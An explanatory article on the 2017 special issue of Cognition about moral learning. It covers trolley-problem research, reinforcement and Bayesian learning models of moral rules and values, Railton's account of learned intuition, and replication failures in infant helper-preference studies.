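# The 2017 special issue of Cognition on moral learning

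## The question the editors asked, and the papers they gathered

In October 2017 the journal *Cognition* devoted volume 167 to how people learn morality. Fiery Cushman, a psychologist at Harvard University, edited the special issue with two philosophers, Victor Kumar of Boston University and Peter Railton of the University of Michigan. Moral learning here means acquiring moral rules, values and judgments through experience, especially by learning processes that also serve non-moral tasks. The volume contains the editors' introduction and 19 papers, whose authors include philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists.

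### Moral psychology before the issue

Research on morality was scarce in *Cognition* until the mid-2000s and then grew very fast. The cognitive scientists Cohen Priva and Austerweil searched 34 years of the journal's titles and abstracts for trends. They found that words related to morality had become eight times as prominent, a result the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene reported in *The rise of moral cognition* (2014).

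Much of this research used two imaginary emergencies. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a very large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would pull the lever but not push the man, although either act would kill one person and save five. Very few can give a coherent reason for the difference.

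Demaree-Cotton and Kahane (2018), in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, describe the years from about 2000 to 2010 as a "first wave" and name the theories that dominated it. One was the moral grammar theory of John Mikhail and others, the best-known modern form of moral nativism, the view that substantial parts of morality are innate. Its supporters point out that people in many cultures make the same judgments about Switch and Footbridge, apparently without being taught to and without being able to state the principle they are following. Speakers of a language can likewise hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to say why. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition explain this ability by an inborn grammar, and Mikhail and his allies explain moral judgment in the same way.

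The other theories gave intuition and emotion a larger part. Jonathan Haidt argued that quick intuitions produce most moral judgments and that reasons come afterwards. Greene developed a dual-process theory, in which moral judgments come from two kinds of process, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. Railton (2017) reviews the evidence for this theory in *Moral Learning: Conceptual foundations and normative relevance*. When Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains in 2001, cases like Footbridge produced relatively more activity in areas linked to emotion, while cases like Switch produced relatively more in areas linked to working memory and controlled thought. They interpreted this to mean that the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off an alarm that overpowers the slower calculation of lives saved, while the thought of pulling a lever does not. Later experiments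 supported this interpretation. People given a second mental task were less inclined to judge by harms and benefits, and people seemed to be troubled by Footbridge because it involved using their own muscles on the victim.

By 2013 most researchers agreed that their theories needed two systems of some kind, but they disagreed about which two. Cushman (2013) lists the candidates as intuition and reasoning, automaticity and control, and emotion and cognition.

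All of these theories describe a mind that is already in working order. As to how it got that way, the first wave tended to reach for evolution. The grammar theorists said so outright, Haidt traced the disgust people feel at incest to natural selection, and Greene at times suggested that the alarm in Footbridge was an innately supported response to one particular kind of harm. He has since changed his mind. In his own contribution to the issue, Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, writes that he is increasingly convinced that learning plays the dominant role, and that any genetic influence probably works through general-purpose systems. A year before the issue appeared, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, had still described the field as a choice between emotion systems and innate moral grammar, and had offered statistical learning as a third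 option. (The Kumar of that paper is Shikhar Kumar, no relation to the issue's editor that the literature mentions.)

### The editors' framing

Cushman, Kumar and Railton (2017) begin their editors' introduction, *Moral Learning: Psychological and philosophical perspectives*, by saying that fifteen years of progress on the mechanisms behind moral judgment and behaviour had "overshadowed a crucial and complementary question", namely how people learn those mechanisms.

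The question is old. Lawrence Kohlberg had argued decades earlier that people acquire moral understanding in stages, and psychologists have large literatures on moral development and on social learning. Railton looked up "moral development", "social learning" and "moral learning" in Google's count of words in scanned books. Use of "moral development" rose steeply from 1960 to 1980 and then declined, and "social learning" followed nearly the same curve. The search returned no results for "moral learning".

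Railton grants that older traditions already had much of what the label "moral learning" covers. Social learning theorists held that people learn a great deal by watching others, and students of moral development held that moral thought grows along with other abilities. He adds that people acquire moral understanding with the same processes they use to model the physical and social world. Because those processes keep correcting themselves throughout life, a person can do more than absorb the community's norms and may arrive at moral ideas that are new to it.

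Cushman and colleagues also stress that the new research draws on formal methods from other fields, including Bayesian inference, reinforcement learning and other machine-learning techniques. They add that learning and deciding in social matters, and in moral ones above all, "sometimes involves specialized cognitive systems", so using general methods does not commit them to a general-purpose mind.

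*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), which Cushman co-wrote, argues that praise and punishment teach best when the learner treats them as messages about what is worth doing, rather than as rewards to collect, and that this favours learning mechanisms specialised for dealing with a social partner. Railton, a co-author of the introduction, makes a stronger claim in the other direction in his own paper. He claims that highly general processes, such as simulating causes and other people's feelings, are a sufficient foundation for a kind of moral learning that "requires no innate moral faculty". Greene had made a similar argument in 2014. A motorcycle is mechanically more like a lawn mower than a sailboat, but we class it with the sailboat because both are used for transport. He suggested that moral thinking is likewise ordinary mental machinery that we group together by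 its function, which he takes to be cooperation.

These positions are closer than they sound. A specialised system need not be inborn, since practice can also produce specialisation, and a system for social learning need not be specific to morality. The mechanism Ho and colleagues propose would serve a student whose mentor praises short, clear sentences as well as a child whose parent scolds her for hitting. Their case also rests mainly on an analysis of which way of learning would work best, which they compare with existing findings. This falls short of locating a separate mechanism in the brain. Railton accepts that every learner needs some unlearned structure and that innate modules could well play a role. But he doubts that the modules could work unless the child had already learned to tell harm from benefit and intention from accident, which is a good part of the learning they were supposed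 to explain.

### The papers

The editors' review covers how people learn moral values and rules, how they learn about other people's moral character and relationships, and what the emerging models imply for philosophy. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) and *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) are about rules and values. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences* (Siegel, Crockett and Dolan, 2017) is about character. *Moral alchemy* (Magid and Schulz, 2017) and *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle* (Graham, Waytz and colleagues, 2017) discuss attachment and the boundaries of moral concern. Most of the philosophical discussion is in the papers by Railton, Greene and Kumar.

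After the introduction, the papers appear to be printed alphabetically by first author, as they are listed here, rather than grouped by these themes. This order is inferred from the page numbers in the Digitale Bibliotheek, the online catalogue of the Dutch national library, which place the introduction on pages 1 to 10.

| Authors | Pages | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ayars and Nichols | 11–24 | Why do people expect a new rule to forbid doing something and not merely allowing it? |
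| Bear and Knobe | 25–37 | Does "normal" mean what is common, what is good, or a mixture? |
| Blair | 38–45 | What do emotion-based learning systems contribute to moral development? |
| Campbell | 46–57 | How can people learn from moral inconsistency? |
| Graham and colleagues | 58–65 | Which forces widen the circle of moral concern, and which narrow it? |
| Greene | 66–77 | How reliable are the moral intuitions that learning produces? |
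| Heiphetz and Young | 78–90 | When people disagree about morality, do children think only one can be right? |
| Ho and colleagues | 91–106 | Do people learn from praise and punishment as they do from other rewards? |
| Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues | 107–123 | How do people learn what they owe to each other? |
| Kumar | 124–134 | Can the origin of a moral belief help to justify it? |
| Magid and Schulz | 135–150 | How does love for other people change norms? |
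| McAuliffe and colleagues | 151–159 | Are children sensitive to norms about giving? |
| Paluck and colleagues | 160–171 | What do people learn about themselves when they ignore alarming news? |
| Railton | 172–190 | Can general-purpose learning yield moral understanding? |
| Rhodes and Wellman | 191–200 | Do children learn morality by revising an intuitive theory? |
| Siegel and colleagues | 201–211 | How do inferences about character affect blame and praise? |
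| Stagnaro and colleagues | 212–254 | Do incentives to cooperate make people more generous afterwards? |
| Steckler and colleagues | 255–265 | Can nine-month-olds evaluate someone who behaves inconsistently? |
| Walker and Lombrozo | 266–281 | How does explaining a story bear on learning its moral? |

### The borrowed methods

Reinforcement learning means learning the value of actions or outcomes from the gap between expected and received reward. Ho and colleagues use honey to explain how reward differs from value. Eating honey is rewarding in itself. Walking to the right aisle of the grocery store and opening the jar have value because they lead to honey. If the store stops selling honey, the walk gradually loses its value, though eating honey is as rewarding as before.

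There are two ways to work out such values. Model-free learning stores one value for each action in a situation and does not look ahead to consequences. In its simplest form the learner corrects the stored value V after each attempt by the rule

V ← V + α(r − V),

where r is the reward that actually came and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single surprise moves the estimate. Model-based learning instead builds a representation of how actions lead to outcomes, and the learner evaluates the options by looking ahead through it.

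Railton illustrates the difference with his cellar light. He always flips the switch as he starts down the stairs, and the light has always come on, so flipping the switch there has acquired a high stored value. One day the bulb is dead and he is going down to replace it. His model of the situation includes the dead bulb, the dark cellar and the spare bulbs in the cupboard. From these he can put together a plan he may never have carried out before: take a bulb from the cupboard, then go down without touching the switch. He flips the switch anyway, because being at the top of the stairs triggers the stored value, which doesn't reflect the fact that the bulb is dead.

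The habit fades slowly. Suppose the stored value starts at 1, flipping the switch with a dead bulb gives a reward of 0, and α is 0.1. The first flip lowers the value to 0.9, and it takes seven flips to bring it below 0.5. The model, by contrast, has to be updated only once, to record that the bulb is dead.

An animal uses the cruder, model-free method because it takes less computation. Where choices and rewards stay the same, a fully trained model-free learner can choose as well as a model-based one, and with enough repetition, behavior tends to shift from model-based control to habit. Experimenters detect this shift by "devaluation", in which they make something the animal used to want worthless and see whether the animal still works for it.

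In 2013 Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett each applied the distinction to moral judgment. On Cushman's account, a lifetime of seeing violent shoves turn out badly gives shoving a strongly negative stored value, while pulling levers has no such history. Thinking of pushing the man in Footbridge calls up that negative value, which does not depend on what happens to the five workers. In an experiment Cushman and colleagues had published the year before, people disliked performing acts that merely looked harmful, such as hammering on a trouser leg that they knew contained a plastic pipe, or pulling the trigger of a fake gun aimed at the experimenter's face. A stored value would explain their reluctance, but so would an inborn dislike of violent-looking acts, and the experiment does not by itself decide between the two explanations.

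The account still has two processes, but learning now shapes both, and neither is simply "emotion" or "reason". *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (2025) extends the idea from single acts to decision strategies. People who conclude that a past decision was morally wrong then rely less on the strategy that led to it, whether that was following a rule or weighing costs and benefits.

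Bayesian inference deals with hypotheses where reinforcement learning deals with rewards. The learner begins with a probability for each hypothesis, the "prior", and revises it according to how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence. Take a child with a new babysitter who may be strict or lenient. The child thinks the two equally likely, and expects a strict sitter to scold for 80% of spilled drinks and a lenient one for 20%. After one spill and one scolding, the probability that the sitter is strict is

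(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A second scolding takes it to about 94%. Nobody has told the child anything about the sitter. The claim is only that the child's revisions come close to these, whether or not the child calculates consciously.

The prior matters a good deal. If the child had begun by giving strictness a probability of only 10%, the first scolding would have raised it to about 31%. Every Bayesian learner starts with some prior, as Railton concedes when he says that the answer to "nature vs. nurture" is always both. Part of the dispute with moral nativism can therefore be stated more exactly as a disagreement about how much moral content the first priors contain and how easily experience can overturn them.

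## How rules and values could be inferred from other people

Parents mostly tell children "no" or "don't" and rarely explain how far a prohibition extends. Yet people end up with rules that have definite limits. Most of us think it wrong to steal, for example, but don't think we must prevent every theft. Nativists take the gap between this limited evidence and the resulting rules as a sign of inborn principles. Shaun Nichols and his colleagues reply that learners have more evidence than it seems, because they can also notice which examples never come up.

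### Narrow rules and broad rules

Nichols and colleagues borrowed their main idea, the size principle, from research on how children learn words. When several hypotheses fit the evidence, each further example favours the one that covers the fewest cases. The philosopher Joshua May illustrates this with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (2023). A friend picks one die from a set with between six and ten sides, rolls it twelve times and never gets more than a 5. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but they would be a strange coincidence with the ten-sided one. The rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by about 460 to 1.

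In general, the probability of seeing n examples if hypothesis h is true is

P(examples | h) = (1/size(h))ⁿ,

where size(h) is the number of cases the hypothesis covers. Suppose a narrow rule covers four kinds of case and a broad rule covers the same four and four more. Three examples turn up, and all of them fit the narrow rule. Their probability is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)³, or 1 in 512, under the broad one. The examples favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1, and a learner who started out undecided should now be about 89% confident in it.

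The formula assumes that the examples are a random draw from everything the rule forbids, but parents don't sample that way. If they scold only for what they happen to see, the child can infer less from the missing examples than the formula implies.

Nichols and his colleagues used the size principle to explain why people distinguish between doing and allowing. Suppose a parent scolds a child for bringing mud into the kitchen. The rule may be act-based and forbid only bringing mud in, or it may be consequence-based and also forbid leaving mud that a brother brought in. Every violation of the first rule also violates the second, so the act-based rule is the smaller hypothesis. According to May, recorded conversations suggest that children often hear only about what they themselves should or shouldn't do. If so, the size principle favours the act-based reading.

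But people adopt that reading faster than the size principle alone would predict. Participants in the 2016 experiments inferred an act-based rule after a single violation, in which someone had caused the outcome on purpose. With the sizes in the example above, one violation favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1, so the participants seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence.

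Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn to expect new rules to be act-based, though an innate bias would also explain the expectation. They call what people learn an overhypothesis, an expectation about what kind of rule or category a new case will be. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the idea in 1955 with bags of marbles. Someone who has emptied several bags and found each to be all one colour will expect the rest of a new bag to be blue after seeing one blue marble. Likewise, people who have mostly met act-based rules will expect the next one to be act-based.

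Ayars and Nichols tested whether experience can shift this expectation. In their first study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules, and then met a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome. In the second study, participants who had learned three consequence-based rules were more likely to expect another than participants who had learned only one. An overhypothesis should grow stronger as examples accumulate in this way, whereas the first result might have been explained by a single striking example. In the third study, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict-liability laws, which a person can break by accident. Those who had read the strict-liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents.

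So a few examples can shift the bias. This is evidence against a fixed innate bias, but not against an innate starting point that experience adjusts, which would produce the same results. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that people *might* acquire the bias by learning. To find out whether it has an innate starting point, researchers could study children who haven't yet learned many rules, or people who grew up with an unusual mixture of rules.

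### Whom a rule covers

The size principle also makes predictions about whom a rule applies to. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) tested these predictions in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, using an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants. Most of their 480 adult participants saw two groups on the island, the Hibbles and the Glerks, with some members of each wearing ribbons. They watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each labelled "against the rule". Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

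If the rule applied to everyone, it would be quite a coincidence for all four offenders to come from a small minority, but not for them to come from a large majority. Adults responded to group size in this way, though much less strongly than the formula predicts.

| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Applied the rule to the other group: unbiased Bayesian learner | Applied the rule to the other group: adults | Prior for an inclusive rule that would yield the adults' figure |
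|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 91% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 69% |

Partington and colleagues infer that people start with a bias towards inclusive rules, which may itself be an overhypothesis. They point out that a learner needs some such bias, since the size principle would otherwise always favour the narrowest rule that fits. The last column, which follows from their formula but is not in their paper, shows that no single prior fits all three islands if we read the adults' answers as degrees of confidence. This may be because people don't treat four offenders in a row as four independent pieces of evidence. The experiment supports the direction of the size principle better than it supports the exponent.

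The researchers also tested 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds confined the rule to the offenders' group in 33% of trials when that group was small and in 18% when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 8% and 15% of trials, respectively. The younger children therefore usually applied the rule beyond the offenders' group regardless of its size, although the rules they stated did vary with group size.

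This finding fits poorly with a view that the psychologists Chalik and Rhodes had defended, that children assume every norm applies only within some social category. Their evidence came largely from general statements about groups, such as "Hibbles eat purple berries", which may lead children to think in categories more than labelled violations do. Rhodes also wrote, with Wellman, the special issue's paper on moral learning as the revision of an intuitive theory, the set of connected expectations a child uses to explain what people do. That broader idea is compatible with the island results, because children who expect rules to cover everyone at five, and let the evidence narrow them at eight, may well have revised such a theory.

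### How far statistical learning reaches

In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols builds these findings into a general theory. He uses statistical learning to explain both the act-based bias and why people assume that anything not forbidden by a rule is permitted. If a teacher is listing what is forbidden, the learner can take an act's absence from the list as evidence that it is allowed.

He also explains why people treat some moral claims as true everywhere and others as true only relative to a group. He compares them to an Australian child who learns that July is a winter month and then hears people in films call it a summer month. The child can make sense of the disagreement by concluding that both claims are right, each for its own hemisphere. In the experiments reported in *Rational learners and metaethics*, Ayars and Nichols found that people use consensus in a similar way when they infer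 whether a moral claim is universally true.

May finds much of Nichols's account convincing but thinks it relies too heavily on what parents tell their children. Parents say "don't lie" and seldom list the exceptions. Children may learn about white lies partly by reinforcement, when they find that nobody punishes these lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much. May adds that broad rules are very common, since people wrong each other all the time by failing to do things, such as paying a debt, washing the dishes or remembering a birthday.

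The size principle can account for broad rules, since one scolding for a forgotten birthday is enough to rule out a purely act-based reading. The overhypothesis faces a larger problem, because it depends on the claim that most rules people learn are act-based. If children constantly hear about things they failed to do, they have less reason to expect the next rule to concern only what they do.

Bayesian inference is also limited to hypotheses that the learner can already entertain. A child who weighs "don't cause this" against "don't allow this" must already have the concepts of causing, allowing and forbidding. Statistical learning explains how the child chooses between the rules, but not where the concepts came from.

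*Moral Learning*, a 2018 chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Moral Epistemology*, finds significant limitations in statistical learning and in two rivals, habit learning and affective attunement (the tuning of emotional responses by experience). May's example of white lies suggests one response, which is to look for more than one mechanism. Instruction could supply the rule against lying, and reinforcement could supply some of its exceptions.

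### Whose interests count, and how much

Many moral choices are about how much to give up, and for whom. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues represent a person's answer as a utility function:

U(i) = (1 − γ) · R(i) + γ · Σ a(j) · R(j)

R(i) is person i's own welfare, and the sum runs over everyone else. a(j) is how much i cares about person j, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight other people get relative to oneself. The function is recursive because each person's utility depends on other people's utilities. In an extended version, people also care about those their loved ones care about.

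Nobody could learn a separate a(j) for every person they might meet. The model therefore derives it from a few principles:

a(j) = φ(j) + the weights of all the principles that apply to j

The principles concern kin, members of one's group, people one exchanges favours with, members of a wider cooperative community, and all people. Oneself also has a weight, and all the weights add up to 1. The term φ(j) stands for any personal feeling about j that the principles don't account for. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call a set of weights a "moral theory".

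An invented example shows how this works. Ana puts 0.5 on herself, 0.3 on kin, 0.1 on her group and 0.1 on all people, so γ is 0.5. She can give up 10 units of welfare to provide someone else with 30. Her cousin Ben counts as kin, as a group member and as a person, so his a is 0.5. Helping him is worth

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 2.5,

which beats doing nothing, and she helps. For a stranger from another group a is only 0.1, the sum comes to −3.5, and she refuses.

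Someone watching Ana can infer her values from her choices. The observer can learn little from her gift to Ben alone, because a completely impartial person, who puts a weight of 0.5 on herself and 0.5 on all people, would value Ben just as highly and make the same gift. But the impartial person would also have helped the stranger, so Ana's refusal shows that her generosity depends on who is asking. In the model, choices are somewhat random, with better options more likely, so one odd decision doesn't overturn everything the observer has learned.

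The inference is also hierarchical. The observer assumes that members of a group tend to have similar weights, and estimates both the group's average and each individual's weights. She can therefore make a reasonable guess about a member she has never seen make a choice. In a simulated society of 20 people in two groups, a learner who mostly saw her kin and her own group quickly worked out their weights but stayed unsure about the other group. She saw between 500 and 2,000 decisions, all different. That is few compared with the number of situations she might meet, but far more than the single violation in the rule experiments.

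Knowing people's weights means knowing a good deal about their character, and observers use this knowledge. In their paper for the issue, Siegel and colleagues found that people's view of someone's character changes how much the consequences of that person's choices affect blame and praise.

Caring about others can also change what counts as a moral matter, even when one's principles stay the same. Magid and Schulz call this "moral alchemy". Their example is Pogs, the collectible cardboard discs of the 1990s. Snapping a Pog in two is normally not wrong, but it is wrong for a parent to do it in front of their child, who has just said that Pogs are the best thing ever. The child's welfare now depends on Pogs, and the parent's utility depends on the child's welfare, even if the parent admires Pogs no more than before.

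In the first experiment, people who believed a loved one cared about a behaviour more than they themselves did were more likely to think third parties would see it as wrong. In the second, people rated such behaviour as more morally important than the same behaviour outside a caring relationship. On this account, the obligation lasts only as long as the loved one cares about the behaviour.

### How learners set their own weights

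A learner can work out what other people value without coming to value the same things. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that learners adopt weights by "value alignment", in which a learner brings her values into line with those of other people and with her own feelings. In AI research, the phrase usually means making a machine's goals match human ones, an application the paper mentions only near its end.

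*External alignment* is the part that concerns other people. The learner chooses her weights w to make this quantity as large as possible:

−Σ a(i) · Σ (w(p) − wᵢ(p))²

The inner sum runs over the principles p and measures how far her weights are from person i's. The outer sum counts each person in proportion to how much she values them. The best solution is a weighted average of these people's weights. If a girl values her mother at 0.8 and her uncle at 0.2, and her mother puts a weight of 0.6 on kin and her uncle 0.1, her own weight on kin will be 0.5.

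This process is self-reinforcing. A child who loves only her mother adopts her mother's concern for the group and begins to value its other members, so their weights start to influence hers too. In the simulations, learners with a strong attachment to a caregiver copied that caregiver, while those with a weak attachment moved towards the average of their group.

Learners can infer rules and values from praise and punishment if they read them as messages rather than rewards, as Ho and colleagues argue. In one of their examples, a toddler named Maria is struggling to open a box. Her mother encourages her and then has to leave, but Maria keeps trying, presumably because she took the encouragement to mean that she was on the right track. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, what a scolding teaches also depends on who gives it. The learner can infer something about the scolder's values from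 any scolding, but she has a reason to adopt those values only if she cares about the scolder. In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared teaching by reinforcement with teaching by communication and found that people use feedback to communicate.

External alignment can spread and mix the values that a society already has, but it cannot produce new ones. For that the model has *internal alignment*, in which the learner adjusts her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. She tries to make this as large as possible:

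−Σ [a(i) − the weights of the principles that apply to i]²

Suppose Ana falls in love with Dan, who belongs to another group. Her principles give him a weight of 0.1 and her feelings add 0.5, so she values him at 0.6. The only principle that covers Dan is the one about all people. If Ben, Dan and the stranger are the only people she knows, and her weight on herself stays at 0.5, the best compromise is to raise her weight on all people to 0.35, halfway between Dan's 0.6 and the stranger's 0.1. Helping the stranger is now worth 0.25, so she helps him, though she feels nothing in particular for him. If she had known nine such strangers, the weight would have risen only to 0.15 and she would still have refused.

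Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues contrast the two mechanisms as loving a saint and loving a sinner. A prejudiced man who admires Martin Luther King can copy King's impartial values. Huckleberry Finn, who grows fond of the runaway slave Jim, changes his own principles to include him. In the simulations, a learner who came to hate one member of another group moved towards narrower principles instead.

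### Fast and slow moral change

To see how these mechanisms would work over time, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society whose members cared mostly about their kin and group. In each generation, new learners watched the previous generation, inferred its values and set their own. Some of them also became attached to one person besides their caregiver.

When learners formed these attachments at random, about half crossed group lines, and the outcome depended heavily on how many learners had one. With 5% of learners, values changed very little. With 15%, the society became impartial, but only after many generations. With 25%, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When attachments instead followed everyday contact, which was mostly within groups, impartial principles took around ten generations to become dominant, even when 25% of learners had an attachment. Without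 internal alignment, values hardly changed.

A moral exemplar could shift values within a single generation, and the shift was larger when the exemplar influenced 75% of people rather than 25%. The effect kept growing only if the exemplar continued to inspire later generations, as might happen through retold stories. Societies that were already impartial stayed impartial when people formed new attachments inside their own groups, an effect called a "moral ratchet". The ratchet was tested only with affection. Hatred narrowed the values of individual learners, so a society with enough hatred might well become less impartial.

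The simulations show what follows from their assumptions and contain no data on real moral change. The most important assumption is that people resolve a conflict between love and principle by changing the principle. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues acknowledge other possible responses. A homophobic father whose son is gay may treat him as an exception, love him less, or never notice the inconsistency. Values may also spread for reasons that have little to do with love. *Intuitive Theories and the Cultural Evolution of Morality*, a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, suggests that some moral theories spread because they take little mental effort or improve the reputation of those who hold them.

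American attitudes to gay people offer a partial check on the simulations. May uses the case to show that moral change can look quite unlike statistical rule learning, and attributes much of the shift to people learning that a child, friend or colleague they already loved was gay. This is effectively internal alignment, though May does not call it that. It may also explain the speed of the change, because gay people are born into families of every kind, so these attachments were already spread across society, much as in the random simulation. But the polls May cites show attitudes changing across a wide range of age groups, so the arrival of new generations can account for only a small part of the change. In the simulations, each generation sets its weights once and then passes them on, whereas many Americans evidently changed theirs in middle age.

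## Railton's account of moral intuition as a learned model

The learners in the previous section end up with rules and weights that someone could write down. Railton wants to explain the immediate sense that an act is wrong, which people often have without being able to say why. He argues that this sense comes from a large model of the world that each person builds through experience. The model covers what causes what and how good or bad things are for the people they happen to. Someone who imagines an act uses the model to simulate how it would go and how it would look to others, but is conscious only of a feeling that the act is, say, callous or hard to defend. Railton accepts the nativists' comparison of moral intuition to a native speaker's ear for grammar, but he thinks people learn both.

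### Six marks of moral learning

"Learning" implies success, since nobody can learn that the earth is flat. A theory of moral learning therefore seems to need a view about which moral theory is correct. Railton avoids choosing one by listing features that most moral theories share. Moral thinking is meant to be impartial, general, consistent and independent of any special authority, and to guide what people think and do. Science shares these five features but lacks the sixth, which is that harm and benefit to those affected matter in themselves.

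Railton's list is not entirely neutral about what counts as moral. In *Is morality a gadget?*, the psychologist Heyes (2019) discusses Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders as a sign of respect for authority. Many people would call that respect a moral value, but it does not fit well with Railton's fourth feature, so by his criteria the children may have learned only a social norm.

### Maps without the self at the centre

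Railton uses a rat in a maze to illustrate how such learning could work. Rats represent places relative to themselves, but they also form a map of the maze that doesn't depend on where they are standing. Brain recordings show them using this map. When a rat reaches an important fork, activity in the map runs ahead down the alternative paths. If the rat chooses one and doesn't hear the click of the food tray, the activity can spread back and down the other arm, and the rat turns round. While the rat rests, the activity retraces the maze, concentrating on parts the rat has seldom explored, and begins to put together short cuts the rat has never taken.

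Railton thinks infants map people in a similar way, because a map that isn't centred on oneself predicts better. Suppose an adult plays favourites, and a child is the favourite. From the child's own position, the adult looks simply good. But favourites change, so the child needs to notice the favouritism even while benefiting from it.

This explains why a child would represent other people's interests accurately, but not why the child would care about them, since a con artist also needs an accurate model of his victims. Railton attributes the caring to empathy. At nine or ten months, infants who see someone in distress begin to attend to that person rather than to their own upset, and in their second year they increasingly try to help or console.

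Railton also draws on earlier work by Blair, another contributor to the issue, who argued that psychopathic people have trouble learning from unpleasant outcomes. They fail to foresee harm to themselves as well as to others, and Railton suggests that psychopathy may be partly a learning disorder.

Even empathy may be learned. Heyes points out that newborns cry more at a recording of their own crying than at another newborn's, which suggests that they have come to associate the sound with feeling distressed. After 16 trials of smiling at grimaces and grimacing at smiles, adults tended to respond that way automatically. If she is right, Railton's account needs even less innate structure than he assumes.

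### Helpers and hinderers

The best-known evidence that infants evaluate people who have done nothing to them comes from an experiment that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom published in 2007. Infants of six to ten months watched a red circle with googly eyes try twice to climb a hill and fail. On the third attempt, either a yellow triangle pushed it to the top from behind or a blue square pushed it back to the bottom. When the experimenters offered the infants both shapes, most reached for the helper. Railton wrote in 2016 that infants show such preferences "with high reliability".

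Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, pointed out that in the experiment the climber bounced when it reached the top with the helper, and that the hinderer collided with it. Infants might simply have liked the shape that went with the bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, the direction of the climber's gaze, and concluded that infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal.

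Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference. According to Heyes, it appeared in only 37% of experiments by outside researchers. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, but 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper, the number expected by chance. Later, 37 laboratories jointly ran the hill experiment using a common protocol. Reporting the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca and colleagues (2025) present evidence against the preference and conclude that it is weaker than earlier estimates, develops later, or doesn't exist.

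McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, a group that includes Hamlin, say in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether the phenomenon, the procedure or something else, such as the pandemic, is responsible. The procedure may well matter, since *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found a preference for helpers after replacing the hill with a scene involving a ball and measuring where infants looked rather than what they reached for. However, the infants had difficulty with characters who behaved inconsistently.

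Another recent finding suggests that the infants' map may contain people's attachments to particular others rather than impartial evaluations of their character. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants expected a helper to act the same way in a new situation only if the recipient was the same. They seem to have learned that A cares about B, rather than that A is kind. Such a map still describes other people without including the infant, as Railton's analogy requires.

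The failed replications weaken nativism more than Railton's account, because if the preference appears later than researchers thought, children have more time to learn it. Railton does lose evidence that such evaluation begins in the first year, so he has to rely more on studies of older children. By three or four, children in many cultures treat hitting as worse than breaking a school rule, and they resist a new rule that tells them to hurt someone. Some children in families that eat meat become vegetarians from about the age of six, and they cite animal suffering more often than children raised as vegetarians do.

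### Learning from people and learning about them

By the age of three or four, however, a child has spent years around adults who already have moral views. Heyes complains more broadly that research on moral learning conflates two ways in which those adults could matter. Children can learn *about* other people, as when they learn to recognise faces by seeing them, and the people they look at need not be good at recognising faces themselves. Children can also learn *from* other people, who pass on a skill they already have. A child learning to read aloud, for example, has to hear the right words while looking at the page, and only someone who can read will reliably supply them.

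Moral learning could involve learning about people or learning from them. A child who sees that hitting makes people cry has learned about people, while one who notices her parents stiffen when she boasts may have learned from them, even if they didn't mean to teach her. As Heyes puts it, norms can "leak out" of people. She cites a study in which Chalik and Rhodes recorded parents talking with their four-year-olds over a picture book. The parents were equally likely to say that people should help members of their own group and outsiders, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why people should help their own group.

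The distinction matters because moral ideas can evolve culturally only if they are passed on, which requires learning from others. It also weakens one of Railton's arguments. He infers that children work out the difference between moral and conventional rules for themselves, since most parents are unlikely to reward them explicitly for noticing it. But parents can leak this difference without explicit rewards, by sounding shocked at cruelty and merely tired at bad table manners. The young vegetarians are harder for Heyes to explain, although a family that eats meat may still teach its children to be kind to animals.

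Heyes wants researchers to spend less time on modelling and more on observing what children hear and see. She also wants them to test explanations in which people use a model of the situation against simpler, model-free ones. Railton offers a model-based explanation of the trolley cases, and Cushman offers a model-free one.

### Two explanations of Footbridge

Cushman's explanation, described earlier, is that shoving people carries a strongly negative stored value and pulling levers doesn't. He adds that people can also acquire stored values from films or from what others tell them, so someone who has never shot anybody can still recoil from firing a fake gun. The theory also predicts that pushing a man off the bridge with one's hands should seem worse than doing it with one's buttocks, because harmful shoves usually involve hands.

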